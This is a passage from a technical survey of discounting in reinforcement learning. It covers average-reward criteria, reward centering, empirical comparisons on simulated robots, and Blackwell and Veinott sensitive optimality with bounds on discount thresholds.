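The objection is correct if taken far enough. Bowling and colleagues note that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone guarantee a suitable reward if it may depend on the whole history. Each step's reward is how much that step changes the utility of the history so far, and with γ = 1 these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But an agent would need to remember everything to compute such a reward, and it could not learn from repetition because no two situations would count as the same state.

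The cliff needs much less. One option is to add a state that means "the walk has ended", with a value of 0, and pretend that staying on the high path leads there 44% of the time. With γ = 0.9, the effective factor is 0.9 × 0.556 = 0.5, as required. If staying on the middle path is also given a pretended 2.8% chance of ending the walk, all the utilities are correct. But these endings never happen, so a program that learns from real experience would have to simulate them. The method also cannot produce a factor above 1.

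Another option is to store a number w, initially 1, in the state and multiply each reward by it. After every action the agent multiplies w by Γ/γ. On the high path with γ = 0.9, the rewards become 25, 13.9, 7.7 and so on, and their discounted sum is 50. This method also works for factors above 1, but w and the rewards can then grow without limit.

The objection therefore weakens the claim that a constant γ cannot express these preferences, but not the claim that the axioms do not imply a constant γ. Both repairs keep the varying factor but move it into the transition probabilities or into w, which lets engineers use algorithms designed for a constant γ. The designer must still know Γ, and small errors in it matter. As Pitis notes, raising the average factor from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant reward by more than 10%.

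An agent that serves several goals with different discount rates needs extra state. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, imagines someone who can work or play at each step. Play is worth 0.5 a step with γ = 0.5, and work 0.3 a step with γ = 0.9. The total value is 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing once and then working forever, 3.18 for playing twice and then working forever, and 1.00 for playing forever. The person therefore plays now and plans to work from the next step on. But the totals are the same at every step, so they keep choosing to play and end up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

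Pitis proves that the problem is general. If the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and are indifferent whenever every separate goal is, then no combined reward that depends only on the current state and action can represent goals with different discount factors. The remedy is to keep track of one weight for each goal. After one step of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working forever is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the person starts work as planned.

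The remedy increasingly favours the patient goal. After ten steps, the weight of play relative to work has fallen to about 0.3% of its original value. If the goals belong to different people, such as a couple who share a household robot, the robot will eventually almost ignore the less patient person. Pitis also proposes a rule that gives up some consistency to treat successive generations more fairly.

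## Average reward as an alternative objective

Pitis's agent may discount differently in every state, but the far future must eventually stop mattering to it. By contrast, an agent that ranks policies by their average reward per step considers only the long run and needs no discount factor.

### Gain and bias

The gain of a policy π from a starting state s is its long-run average reward per step:

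g_π(s) = lim_(T→∞) (1/T) E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1) | s₀ = s, actions chosen by π ].

The bias is the total by which the policy's rewards from s exceed or fall short of the gain:

h_π(s) = E[ Σ (r_t − g_π) | s₀ = s, actions chosen by π ].

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, illustrate gain and bias with a policy that cycles through three states, A, B and C. It earns 3 on leaving A and nothing otherwise, so the gain is 1. Starting from A, the running total of reward minus gain is 2, 1, 0, repeating. When the total cycles like this, the bias is its average, which is 1 for A. The same calculation gives −1 for B and 0 for C.

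If the gain is the same from every state, one equation links the two quantities:

g_π + h_π(s) = r_π(s) + Σ_s′ P_π(s′ | s) h_π(s′),

where r_π(s) is the expected reward in s under the policy and P_π gives its transition probabilities. For A, the left side is 1 + 1 and the right side is 3 − 1. This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy with γ = 1 and the gain subtracted from each reward. Adding a constant to every bias leaves it true, so it determines the gain and the differences between biases but not their overall level.

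Discounted values contain both numbers. Dewanto and Gallagher trace the following expansion to a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell:

v_γ(s) = g_π/(1−γ) + h_π(s) + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

State A has a discounted value of 11.07 at γ = 0.9 and 101.01 at γ = 0.99. Subtracting g/(1−γ) leaves 1.07 and 1.01, both close to the bias of 1.

In the earlier choice between two loops, always going left has a gain of 0.2 and always going right has a gain of 0.4. Their biases in the choice state are 0.4 and −0.8, because the left loop gives its reward immediately and the right loop gives its reward last. Ignoring the error term, the discounted values are equal when 0.2/(1−γ) + 0.4 = 0.4/(1−γ) − 0.8, which gives an effective horizon of 6 steps and γ ≈ 0.833, close to the exact value of 0.841. With a longer horizon, the difference in gain outweighs the difference in bias. Going right is always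 better under the average criterion, which ignores bias.

### When the starting state does not matter

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in a hall and 2 per step in a garden, and a door connects them. The policy "stay where you are" has an average reward of 1 if the agent starts in the hall and 2 if it starts in the garden, so the policy has no single average reward.

In a unichain MDP, each stationary policy leads the agent into a single group of states, where it keeps circulating, whatever state it started in. The two loops form a unichain MDP, since an agent that always goes right ends up in the right loop from any state.

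The hall and garden are only communicating, which means the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. The best gain is then the same from every state, because an agent in the hall can walk to the garden in a finite number of steps, which do not affect the average. A weakly communicating MDP may also contain states that every policy eventually leaves for good. But if the door opened only from the garden into the hall, the best gain would be 2 from the garden and 1 from the hall.

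Many real environments have such one-way doors. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives the example of losing an arm. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, mention a simulated one-legged robot that cannot get up after a fall, and note that no algorithm can guarantee a good policy if it may enter states it cannot escape. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, show that adding a record of past events to the state can also create one-way doors, so that a communicating environment becomes an MDP that is not communicating. Most convergence proofs for average-reward learning require a communicating MDP, whereas the contraction argument for discounted values works in any finite MDP.

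### The case against discounting in continuing tasks

In 2019, Naik and colleagues argued that discounted reinforcement learning in continuing tasks is not an optimisation problem. Their argument has five steps:

1. An optimisation problem needs a set of candidates and a function that gives each candidate one number.
2. In a continuing task, discounting gives a policy a separate value for every state. A policy counts as optimal only if no other policy has a higher value in any state.
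3. If a program can represent every policy, one of them always passes this test, so the lack of a single number does no harm.
4. Realistic tasks have too many states for that. The program must choose among the policies that its neural network or formula can represent, and the optimal policy is usually not among them.
5. Of the policies that remain, each usually does better than the others in some states and worse in others, so none is the best.

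A small example shows how the last step can happen. An agent alternates between two states, X and Y, whatever it does. Action a gives a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, while action b gives 0 in X and 1.1 in Y. The agent should take a in X and b in Y, but suppose it cannot tell the states apart and must follow the same policy in both. The table uses γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Average of the two | Reward per step |
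|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 5.26 | 4.74 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| Always b | 5.21 | 5.79 | 5.50 | 0.55 |

"Always a" is better from X and "always b" is better from Y. Choosing at random between a and b gives values between theirs, so no available policy is best from both states. "Always b" has the highest average reward.

### Weighting states by how often the policy visits them

A policy's state values can be averaged into a single number. Naik and colleagues argue that a long-lived agent should weight each state by d_π(s), the fraction of time the policy spends there in the long run. The discount factor γ then only scales the average, by the same factor for every policy.

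If the agent's state today follows the distribution d_π, so does its state tomorrow, which means that Σ_s d_π(s) P_π(s′ | s) = d_π(s′). Let J be the weighted average of the discounted values. Replacing each value with its Bellman equation gives

J = Σ_s d_π(s) v_γ(s)
= Σ_s d_π(s) r_π(s) + γ Σ_s′ [ Σ_s d_π(s) P_π(s′ | s) ] v_γ(s′)
= g_π + γ Σ_s′ d_π(s′) v_γ(s′)
= g_π + γJ.

So J = g_π/(1−γ), and J ranks policies in the same order as gain for any γ below 1. In the example, the agent spends half its time in each state, and the averages of 5.00 and 5.50 are ten times the rewards per step, 0.50 and 0.55. The ranking is also the same under any fixed schedule of weights with a finite sum, because the expected reward is g_π at every date.

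Not every discounted algorithm maximises the average reward. Q-learning, for example, picks the action with the highest discounted value in the agent's current state. It does not account for the fact that a different policy would change how often the agent visits each state, or that the policy's values in other states also count towards J.

In the two loops with γ = 0.8, the choice state is worth 1.49 under the left policy and 1.22 under the right policy, so a greedy agent goes left. But the five states on the right loop are worth 1.22, 1.52, 1.90, 2.38 and 2.97, an average of 2, while the five on the left loop average 1. Multiplying these averages by 1−γ gives the gains, 0.4 for the right loop and 0.2 for the left. The agent's only decision is at the choice state, which has the lowest value on the right loop because it is furthest from the reward, and γ determines how much lower that value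 is than the others.

### Discounting from a fixed start

A designer can also keep discounting and rank policies by a single number, Σ μ(s) v_γ(s), where μ is a fixed distribution over starting states. In the table, "always a" is best if the agent always starts in X, and "always b" is best if it is equally likely to start in either state. This objective is as well defined as the average reward, and the policy gradient for the discounted sum over an episode uses it.

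Naik and colleagues considered and rejected this reply. They say that the objective gives too much weight to the start of the agent's life, and that the agent may never return to its starting states and may spend its life in states quite unlike them. These objections suggest that the objective is wrong for a long-lived agent, but they do not show that no objective exists. Their conclusion therefore holds for the usual state-by-state definition of optimality but is too strong as a claim about discounting in general.

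As with the two loops, how much the objections matter depends on why the designer discounts. If the process may stop at any step, the early states deserve extra weight, but if γ only keeps the sums finite, the best available policy depends on a starting state and a number that the designer does not care about. The average reward avoids the dependence on the starting state only when the gain is the same from every state. If a one-way door separated the garden from the hall, one policy could have a higher gain from the garden and another from the hall, and the designer would again need to weight the starting states.

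### A thousand idle steps

Suppose one policy earns 1 per step from the start, while another earns nothing for 1,000 steps and then 1 per step forever. Both have a gain of 1, so the average criterion ranks them equally, even though the first collects 1,000 more, a difference that appears only in the bias. Discounting ranks the first policy higher. At γ = 0.99, the first is worth 100 and the second 0.004, and at γ = 0.9999, they are worth 10,000 and 9,048.

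Hutter notes that no finite initial stretch of rewards can affect the long-run average, and he describes this as a problem. The average-reward criterion can also leave an agent with no best plan, as the overtaking criterion did when the reward grew the longer the agent waited. If the agent receives that reward at every step after the wait, each longer wait gives a higher long-run average.

If every reward after the end of a chess game is 0, every policy has an average reward of 0, whether it wins or loses. Restarting after each game avoids this but changes the goal to reward per move. With 1 point for a win and nothing otherwise, a player that wins 60% of its games and averages 40 moves per game earns 0.015 per move, while one that wins 90% and averages 80 moves per game earns about 0.011.

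For some goals, indifference to the early steps is appropriate. Kazemi and colleagues study requirements that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, such as the requirement that a patrolling robot keep returning to every checkpoint. A robot that ignores the checkpoints for its first hour and then patrols forever meets this requirement. Where the early steps do matter, criteria that also compare biases can break ties between policies with equal gain.

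### When discounted and average values agree

Hutter compared the two criteria without assuming an MDP. He took any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1 and any sequence of positive discount weights γ₁, γ₂, … that never increases and has a finite sum. The weights belong to fixed dates, so an agent that uses them is time consistent. Its discounted value at date k is the weighted average of all rewards from k onwards:

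V_k = (γ_k r_k + γ_(k+1) r_(k+1) + …) / (γ_k + γ_(k+1) + …).

He proved that if V_k and the average of the first m rewards both converge as k and m grow, their limits are equal. Here the discount weights are fixed and the date k increases, whereas in the gain and bias expansion the date is fixed and γ approaches 1.

The long-run average and the limit of V_k may each fail to exist. For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … and exponential weights with γ = 0.9, the average tends to 1/2, but V_k alternates between 0.526 and 0.474. Whether one limit guarantees the other depends on how far ahead the weights reach at date k, measured by the sum of the remaining weights divided by γ_k. For exponential weights this is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), at every date. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to k, V_k has a limit whenever the long-run average exists. If it grows at most in proportion to k, the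 long-run average exists whenever V_k has a limit.

The weights 1/(k(k+1)) satisfy both conditions because their horizon at date k is k+1 steps. An agent that uses them looks further ahead as it ages. In the two-loop example, it prefers a reward of 2 at date k+4 to a reward of 1 at date k once k reaches 10. It chooses at dates 1, 6, 11 and so on, so it goes left twice and then always right. Its long-run average is 0.4, the best possible, yet it still prefers earlier rewards and would not choose 1,000 idle steps over none. Hutter favours weights of this kind because the designer does not have to fix a time scale in advance. However, the agent must know its age, so its policy is not stationary.

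The theorem compares two measures of the same reward stream. It does not imply that maximising one also maximises the other, and an agent with γ = 0.8 still goes left on every trip.

### Learning without a discount factor

The optimality equation for the average reward is

q(s, a) = r(s, a) − g + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ q(s′, a′),

where g is the best gain. In the earlier example of a single state that pays 1 at every step, the undiscounted equation v = 1 + v had no solution. Now it becomes v = 1 − g + v, which g = 1 solves for every v. But without γ the update need not be a contraction, and the program does not know g in advance. Relative value iteration deals with this by subtracting the value of a reference state after each sweep, so that the estimates stop growing.

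Anton Schwartz's R-learning (1993) was the first reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise the average reward, according to Naik and colleagues. It learns action values from rewards minus an estimate of the gain, and updates that estimate only after actions that it rated best. RVI Q-learning, which Jinane Abounadi, Dimitri Bertsekas and Vivek Borkar published in 2001, adapts relative value iteration to learning from experience:

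Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r − f(Q) + max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

f(Q) can be the estimate for one fixed state-action pair or an average over all pairs. In the one-state example, setting f(Q) = Q makes the update Q ← Q + α(1 − Q), so Q approaches 1, the gain.

Differential Q-learning, which Yi Wan, Abhishek Naik and Richard Sutton introduced in 2020, stores its estimate of the gain as a separate number ḡ. It computes the error δ = r − ḡ + max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), then adds αδ to Q(s, a) and a multiple of αδ to ḡ. In *RVI-SAC*, Hisaki and Ono (2024) describe it as a special case of RVI Q-learning and cite proofs that both algorithms converge in weakly communicating MDPs.

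Averaging the observed rewards is simpler, but it can give the wrong answer when the program learns about one policy from another policy's behaviour. In an example from *Reward Centering*, an agent moves along a row of seven states and earns more at the right end than at the left. The policy being evaluated goes left or right with equal probability, and its average reward is 0.25. When the data came from a policy that went right 70% of the time, a running average settled near 0.5, while the estimate based on δ came much closer to 0.25.

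### Subtracting the average but keeping γ

Reward centering uses the same idea in a discounted algorithm. It keeps γ but subtracts an estimate of the gain g from every reward, which removes the term g/(1−γ) from the values. That term is the same in every state, so it doesn't help choose an action, but without centering, a neural network must learn it separately for each state.

In 2024, Naik and colleagues tested reward centering on a queueing task. Jobs with priorities of 1, 2, 4 or 8 arrive one at a time, and the agent decides whether to assign each to one of a limited number of servers. At γ = 0.99, the typical learned value was 268 without centering and 0.42 with it. At γ = 0.999, the values were 1,434 and 0.51. Ordinary Q-learning performed worse as γ approached 1, while Q-learning with centering kept improving up to γ = 1, where it becomes an average-reward method.

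Centering also protects against shifts in the rewards. Adding a constant c to every reward in a continuing task does not change which policy is best, but it adds c/(1−γ) to every value. An error in the estimated gain shifts the values in the same way, so an estimate that is too high by 0.25 lowers every value by 25 at γ = 0.99. Centering makes it easier to start training with a lower γ and raise it later, because most of the resulting change in the values comes from the term that centering removes.

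In episodic tasks, centering rewards by subtracting their average can change which policies are optimal. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step until the exit, the average reward is −1, so every centered reward is 0 and all routes have the same return.

### Results on simulated robots and games

In 2025, Wan and colleagues tested four common discounted algorithms on 15 continuing tasks with simulated robots. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the final reward in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, sometimes only slightly. Adding 100 to every reward lowered it in 59 of the 60, and in 13 of those the trained policy did worse than random actions.

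They then added centering, using an estimate of the gain based on δ. The table gives the improvement in average reward as a percentage of the original algorithm's lead over random actions. They used the best settings they found for both versions.

| Algorithm | Mean improvement | Median improvement | Largest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 10% | 377% |
| TD3 | 22% | 11% | 110% |
| SAC | 158% | 3% | 2,273% |
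| PPO | 9% | 4% | 31% |

The means overstate the usual benefit. The SAC figure comes almost entirely from one task, a swimming robot, and the mean improvement on the other 14 tasks is 7%. On six Atari games, centering improved the DQN algorithm by 11% on average. Performance on these larger tasks still fell as γ approached 1, though much less than without centering, so engineers would still need to tune γ.

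Hisaki and Ono removed γ. Their algorithm, RVI-SAC, combines RVI Q-learning with SAC, an actor-critic method that also rewards the agent for acting unpredictably. They compared it with ordinary SAC at several values of γ on six simulated robots, with ten runs each. SAC did best with γ = 0.999 on the swimming robot and with 0.99 on the other five. RVI-SAC matched or beat SAC's best setting on every robot except HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. The main benefit of RVI-SAC was that it worked across tasks that need different discount factors. They scored each policy on its total reward over 1,000 steps, a long but finite horizon for these robots.

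A later algorithm with the same aim, *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025), also performed well on six simulated robots. The paper mainly compares it with earlier average-reward methods, some of which failed on the harder robots, so the results are weaker evidence about discounting. Kazemi and colleagues report that differential Q-learning reliably found optimal policies for patrol-like requirements in continuing tasks, including cases where earlier methods failed.

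Designers who use average-reward methods do not have to choose γ, but they face another choice if the robot can fall over. The average criterion needs a task that continues, so researchers return a fallen robot to the start and penalize the fall. Hisaki and Ono tested penalties of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500 on a four-legged robot, and 10 worked best. They therefore adjust the penalty automatically to keep falls below a certain frequency, which the designer sets instead.

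Treating a fall as an interruption instead of an ending also changes what the robot learns. Wan and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid both ways using discounted SAC, with a penalty of 10 per fall. When a fall ended the episode, the trained robot fell about once per 10,000 steps and averaged a reward of 6.2 per step. When the task continued after a fall, it fell about 160 times per 10,000 steps and averaged 8.0 per step, because the extra reward from moving faster outweighed the penalties for falling.

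## Blackwell optimality and how close to one the discount factor must be

The average-reward criterion ranks a policy that earns 1 per step from the start equally with one that idles for 1,000 steps first. David Blackwell introduced a stricter test in "Discrete Dynamic Programming" (1962). A policy is Blackwell optimal if there is some γ₀ below 1 such that the policy is optimal for every discount factor between γ₀ and 1. Of the two policies above, only the first passes this test, because earning at once is better for every γ. The definition does not require choosing a particular γ, but an algorithm that discounts does, and it may need a γ extremely close to 1 to produce a Blackwell optimal policy.

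### Why such a policy exists

Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell optimal policy. The proof starts from deterministic stationary policies, which take one fixed action in each state. There are finitely many of them, and for every γ below 1 at least one is optimal.

For a given policy, the Bellman equation is a system of linear equations, one for each state. Solving it by Cramer's rule gives each state's value as a ratio of polynomials in γ, like the values 1/(1−γ⁵) and 2γ⁴/(1−γ⁵) of the two loops. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also a ratio of polynomials. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so the difference either is zero for every γ or changes sign finitely many times.

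With finitely many states and policies, the ranking of policies in each state changes at only finitely many discount factors. Let γ₀ be the largest of these below 1. Between γ₀ and 1 the rankings never change, so a policy that is optimal at one discount factor in this range is optimal at all of them. The same argument splits the whole range from 0 to 1 into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy (Pitera and Stettner, 2026, *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*).

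The argument can fail if there are infinitely many states. In the earlier example of a reward that grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 as the agent waits, the best time to collect it is step 3 at γ = 0.9, step 31 at γ = 0.999 and step 316 at γ = 0.99999. The best plan keeps changing as γ approaches 1, so no plan is Blackwell optimal.

The argument also requires an agent that cares only about the expected total. Pitera and Stettner study risk-sensitive agents, such as one that values an uncertain total S at −(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θS)], where a larger θ means more caution. With θ = 1, this agent values a coin toss between 0 and 2 at 0.57, or 57% of its average. If the toss is far enough away to have a weight of 0.1, it becomes a toss between 0 and 0.2, which the agent values at 0.095, or 95% of its average. Discounting makes the agent less cautious about later rewards, so its best action in a state can depend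 on the date. The agent must then choose among infinitely many time-varying policies, and the proof no longer works.

A weaker result still holds. For simplicity, we assume that every action can lead from any state to any other in one step. Then, for any step n, if γ is close enough to 1, always using the rule that the optimal discounted policy uses at step n would maximise the risk-sensitive version of the long-run average. How close γ must be can depend on n.

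### Veinott's ladder of criteria

The discounted value of a policy is roughly g/(1−γ) + h, where g is its gain and h its bias. The full expansion is simplest in terms of the discount rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ, which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. For small enough ρ,

γv_γ(s) = g(s)/ρ + h(s) + ρy₁(s) + ρ²y₂(s) + …

The factor γ on the left is the same for every policy, so it does not affect any ranking. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) defines the later terms recursively. The term y₁ is the bias the policy would have if the reward in each state were −h, y₂ is the bias it would have if the reward were −y₁, and so on.

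The policy that cycles through A, B and C and earns 3 on leaving A has gain 1 and biases 1, −1 and 0. Replacing the rewards by the negated biases, −1, 1 and 0, gives a running total from A that repeats −1, 0, 0. Its average, −1/3, is y₁(A). At γ = 0.9, where ρ is 1/9, the first three terms give 9 + 1 − 0.037 = 9.963. The exact value, γv_γ(A) = 3γ/(1−γ³), is also 9.963 to three decimals.

If two policies have the same gain and the same bias, the one whose rewards come earlier has the higher y₁. Further terms separate policies that also tie on y₁. In each row of the table, the first stream is better than the second for every γ between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, its advantage grows without limit in the first row, stays at 1 in the second, and shrinks to zero in the third and fourth, faster in the fourth.

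| First stream | Second stream | Discounted difference | First term that differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, … | 1, 1, 1, … | 1/(1−γ) | gain |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 1 | bias |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 0, … | 1−γ | y₁ |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … (then zeros) | 0, 2, 0, 0, … | (1−γ)² | y₂ |

Arthur Veinott turned these terms into a ladder of criteria in "Discrete Dynamic Programming with Sensitive Discount Optimality Criteria" (1969). For a whole number d from −1 upwards, a policy π* is d-sensitive optimal if, for every other policy π and every state s,

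lim inf (as γ → 1) of (1−γ)^(−d) [ v_γ^π*(s) − v_γ^π(s) ] ≥ 0.

At d = −1, multiplying by 1−γ leaves only the difference in gain, so this is the average-reward criterion. At d = 0, a policy must also have the highest bias among those with the highest gain. Jonsson and Voorneveld's ranking of infinite reward streams by the limit of discounted sums uses the d = 0 test, so it ranks the two streams in the third row equally, while the d = 1 test ranks the stream with the earlier reward higher.

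Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, describe the d-sensitive criteria as a lexicographic order that compares policies by gain first, then by bias if the gains tie, then by y₁, and so on up to y_d. A policy is Blackwell optimal exactly when it is d-sensitive optimal for every d. With n states, it is enough to check up to d = n−2. If all transitions are deterministic, far fewer checks are enough, on the order of √n for rewards of a fixed size.

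A Blackwell optimal agent therefore accepts any finite delay for a higher gain, but it still prefers a reward of 1 now to the same reward one step later.

### A threshold near 0.99999

The Blackwell threshold is the smallest value such that every policy optimal for a discount factor above it is Blackwell optimal. It is about 0.841 for the two loops, but it can be far higher in an equally simple MDP.

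Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step from now on, or earn nothing for 1,000 steps and then 1.01 per step forever. The discounted values are 1/(1−γ) and 1.01γ^1000/(1−γ), so waiting is better when

γ^1000 > 1/1.01, or γ > 1.01^(−1/1000) ≈ 0.99999005.

The effective horizon at this threshold is about 100,500 steps. At γ = 0.999, earning at once is worth 1,000 and waiting only 371. Even at γ = 0.99999, earning at once is slightly better, at 100,000 against 99,995. OpenAI Five's longest training horizon, at γ = 0.9997, was about 3,300 steps.

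The expansion gives nearly the same answer. The gains are 1 and 1.01, and the biases are 0 and −1,010, because the waiting agent receives 1.01 less than its gain on each of 1,000 steps. Dividing the difference in bias by the difference in gain gives 1,010/0.01, or 101,000 steps, which is also when the waiting agent's undiscounted total catches up. The table varies only the reward after the wait.

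| Reward per step after the wait | Blackwell threshold | Effective horizon at the threshold (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.999595 | 2,467 |
| 1.1 | 0.999905 | 10,493 |
| 1.01 | 0.999990 | 100,500 |
| 1.001 | 0.999999 | 1,000,500 |

The threshold rises towards 1 as the later reward falls towards 1. But if the later reward is exactly 1, earning at once is better for every γ and the threshold is 0. Raising the later reward from 1 to 1.000001 moves the threshold from 0 to 0.999999999, so an engineer who knows the rewards only approximately cannot determine the threshold from an estimated model.

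In this example, an agent with γ = 0.999 falls below the threshold but loses only 1% of its long-run reward, and its total reward shows no loss until step 101,000. Rare disasters can also produce high thresholds, and the loss from falling below them is then much larger.

### Upper and lower bounds

Allamigeon and colleagues ask how high the threshold can be in an MDP of a given size. Their MDPs have n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are all fractions with denominator M. Rewards such as 1.01 can be made whole by multiplying every reward by 100, which does not change which policies are optimal. Their results also cover games in which two players with opposed interests each control some of the states.

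Without such restrictions no bound is possible, because the threshold in the example can be arbitrarily close to 1 with the same number of states. Whole numbers help because of a result about polynomials that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Which of two policies is better depends on the sign of a polynomial in ρ with whole-number coefficients, so their order can change only at its roots. When ρ is tiny, the lowest-order non-zero term dominates. Its coefficient is at least 1 in absolute value, so the other terms can cancel it only if ρ is not too small. If H is the largest coefficient in absolute value, no positive root is below 1/(2H). For example, 1 − 1000ρ has its root at 0.001, and the bound is 0.0005.

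Allamigeon and colleagues improved on earlier bounds by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which gives polynomials of lower degree with smaller coefficients. If ρ* is the discount rate at the Blackwell threshold, they prove that

1/ρ* ≤ 4 W M^(n−1) C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The last factor grows roughly like 2^n. Since 1/ρ equals 1/(1−γ) − 1, this is a limit on the effective horizon that an agent could need. Some earlier bounds contained M^(2n−1) instead of M^(n−1).

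They also construct MDPs in which 1/ρ* is at least (2W−1)M^(n−1). In each, an agent can stay safe and earn 0, or take a prize of 2W−1 and risk a series of accidents. Each accident happens with probability 1/M, and otherwise the agent returns to the start unharmed. After n−1 accidents in a row, the agent enters a state where it loses 1 at every step forever.

With a prize of 1, M = 10 and n = 4, each prize carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a permanent loss. An agent declines the prize only if its effective horizon is longer than about 1,000 steps. With n = 7, the risk is one in a million, and the agent needs a horizon of about a million steps to decline. An agent with a shorter horizon takes the prize every time and is certain to fall into the trap eventually. Its long-run average is −1 instead of 0, so even average-optimal behaviour can require a very long horizon.

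In this family the upper and lower bounds depend on M in the same way, but they differ by a factor that grows like 2^n. Allamigeon and colleagues call closing this gap an important open problem. For n = 7, M = 10 and W = 1, their upper bound is 280 million steps and their example needs about a million.

In deterministic MDPs, M is 1 and the chain of accidents does not apply, so hard cases come from loops. For example, an agent may either stay put and earn 0, or go round a loop whose rewards are ten losses of 1 followed by eleven gains of 1. The loop's average reward is positive, but because the gains come late, it is worth entering only above γ ≈ 0.991, an effective horizon of about 111 steps. Doubling the loop's length nearly quadruples this horizon. In general, a loop's value has the same sign as the polynomial in γ whose coefficients are the loop's rewards, so finding a high threshold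 amounts to finding a polynomial with small integer coefficients and a root very close to 1.

Using such polynomials, Allamigeon and colleagues show that 1/ρ* can exceed e^(c(n log n)^(1/3)) for some constant c. Their upper bound for rewards of a fixed size is e^(c′√n log n) for another constant c′. With both constants set to 1, the exponents for 1,000 states are about 19 and 218. Narrowing this gap probably requires progress on an old problem about how many times a polynomial with small coefficients can have 1 as a root.

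In deterministic problems, the worst-case bound on 1/ρ is much smaller for the weaker criteria in Veinott's hierarchy. For d-sensitive optimality with small d, the bound is 4W C(n+1, d+4), which for the average criterion grows only like Wn³. The example with the 1,000-step wait has 1,001 states and W = 101. Its bound for the average criterion is about 68 billion steps and its general Blackwell bound has more than 300 digits, while the true value of 1/ρ is about 100,500. An engineer who used either bound to set γ would choose a horizon far longer than necessary.

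A longer horizon requires more data as well as more computation. Allamigeon and colleagues cite learning methods whose need for data grows with the cube of the effective horizon, apart from logarithmic factors. By that measure, a horizon of 100,500 steps needs about a billion times as much data as the 100-step horizon of γ = 0.99.

Hard cases may be rare when transitions are deterministic. All known deterministic algorithms for two-player games of this type take exponential time in the worst case. In *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) show that variants of policy iteration finish in polynomial time on average when a little random noise is added to the rewards. This suggests that the worst cases depend on finely balanced rewards. The result is about running time and does not bound the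 threshold in every game. It also does not extend to games with random transitions, for which they cite a 2023 proof that policy iteration can remain slow after such noise. The chain of accidents likewise keeps its high threshold under small changes to the rewards, because that threshold comes mainly from the transition probabilities.

### Learning a Blackwell optimal policy from data

An agent that has to learn its environment faces an additional difficulty, which Boone and Tuynman illustrate with two policies. One averages a reward of 2 per step and also collects a single reward of 3 on the way. The other averages 2 + θ per step and collects no extra reward. The second policy is Blackwell optimal if θ is above 0, and the first is otherwise.

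Suppose θ is exactly 0. However much data the agent has, its estimate of θ will be slightly above 0 about half the time, so if it computes the best policy for its estimated model, it will be wrong about half the time.

Boone and Tuynman treat near-ties as ties. Their algorithm, HOPE, explores at random and builds an estimated model. It then works up the ladder, keeping at each rung every action within a tolerance of the best. After t steps the tolerance is t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. Estimation errors typically shrink like t^(−1/2), so they eventually fall well below the tolerance, and the algorithm identifies true ties. If θ is 0.05, the algorithm at first treats it as a tie, but the tolerance drops below 0.05 after 160,000 steps. Boone and Tuynman prove that, for every rung of the ladder, the chance of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero.

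Boone and Tuynman prove that an algorithm can stop after a finite time and declare its policy optimal with, say, 95% confidence if and only if the MDP has a single Bellman optimal policy. They call a policy Bellman optimal if no action looks better than the one it chooses, judged first by the policy's gain and then, among actions that tie on gain, by its bias. At θ = 0 both policies in the example are Bellman optimal, although only one is Blackwell optimal.

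The reason is that an arbitrarily small change to the rewards and transition probabilities can make one or another of several Bellman optimal policies the only policy with the highest gain, and no finite amount of data can rule out such a change. The condition is therefore the same for average-reward, bias and Blackwell optimality, so aiming only for the highest average reward does not make it easier to know when to stop.

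When the Bellman optimal policy is unique, the algorithm stops once its margin of error is smaller than a quantity it can calculate from the estimated model. That quantity shrinks with the gap between the best action and the next best, so the algorithm still runs for a long time when the two are nearly tied. The theory also assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, which excludes the permanent trap in the chain of accidents. Boone and Tuynman suggest aiming for nearly optimal policies instead.

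### The shortest of the most accurate answers

Ayoub and colleagues apply Blackwell optimality to language models that reason step by step before they answer. A correct answer that ends at token τ earns γ^(τ−1), and a wrong one earns 0. Let p be the model's chance of answering correctly, L the average length of its correct answers and H the limit on length. They show that the model's expected discounted reward is

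p [ 1 − (1−γ)(L−1) ] + an error of at most ½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)².

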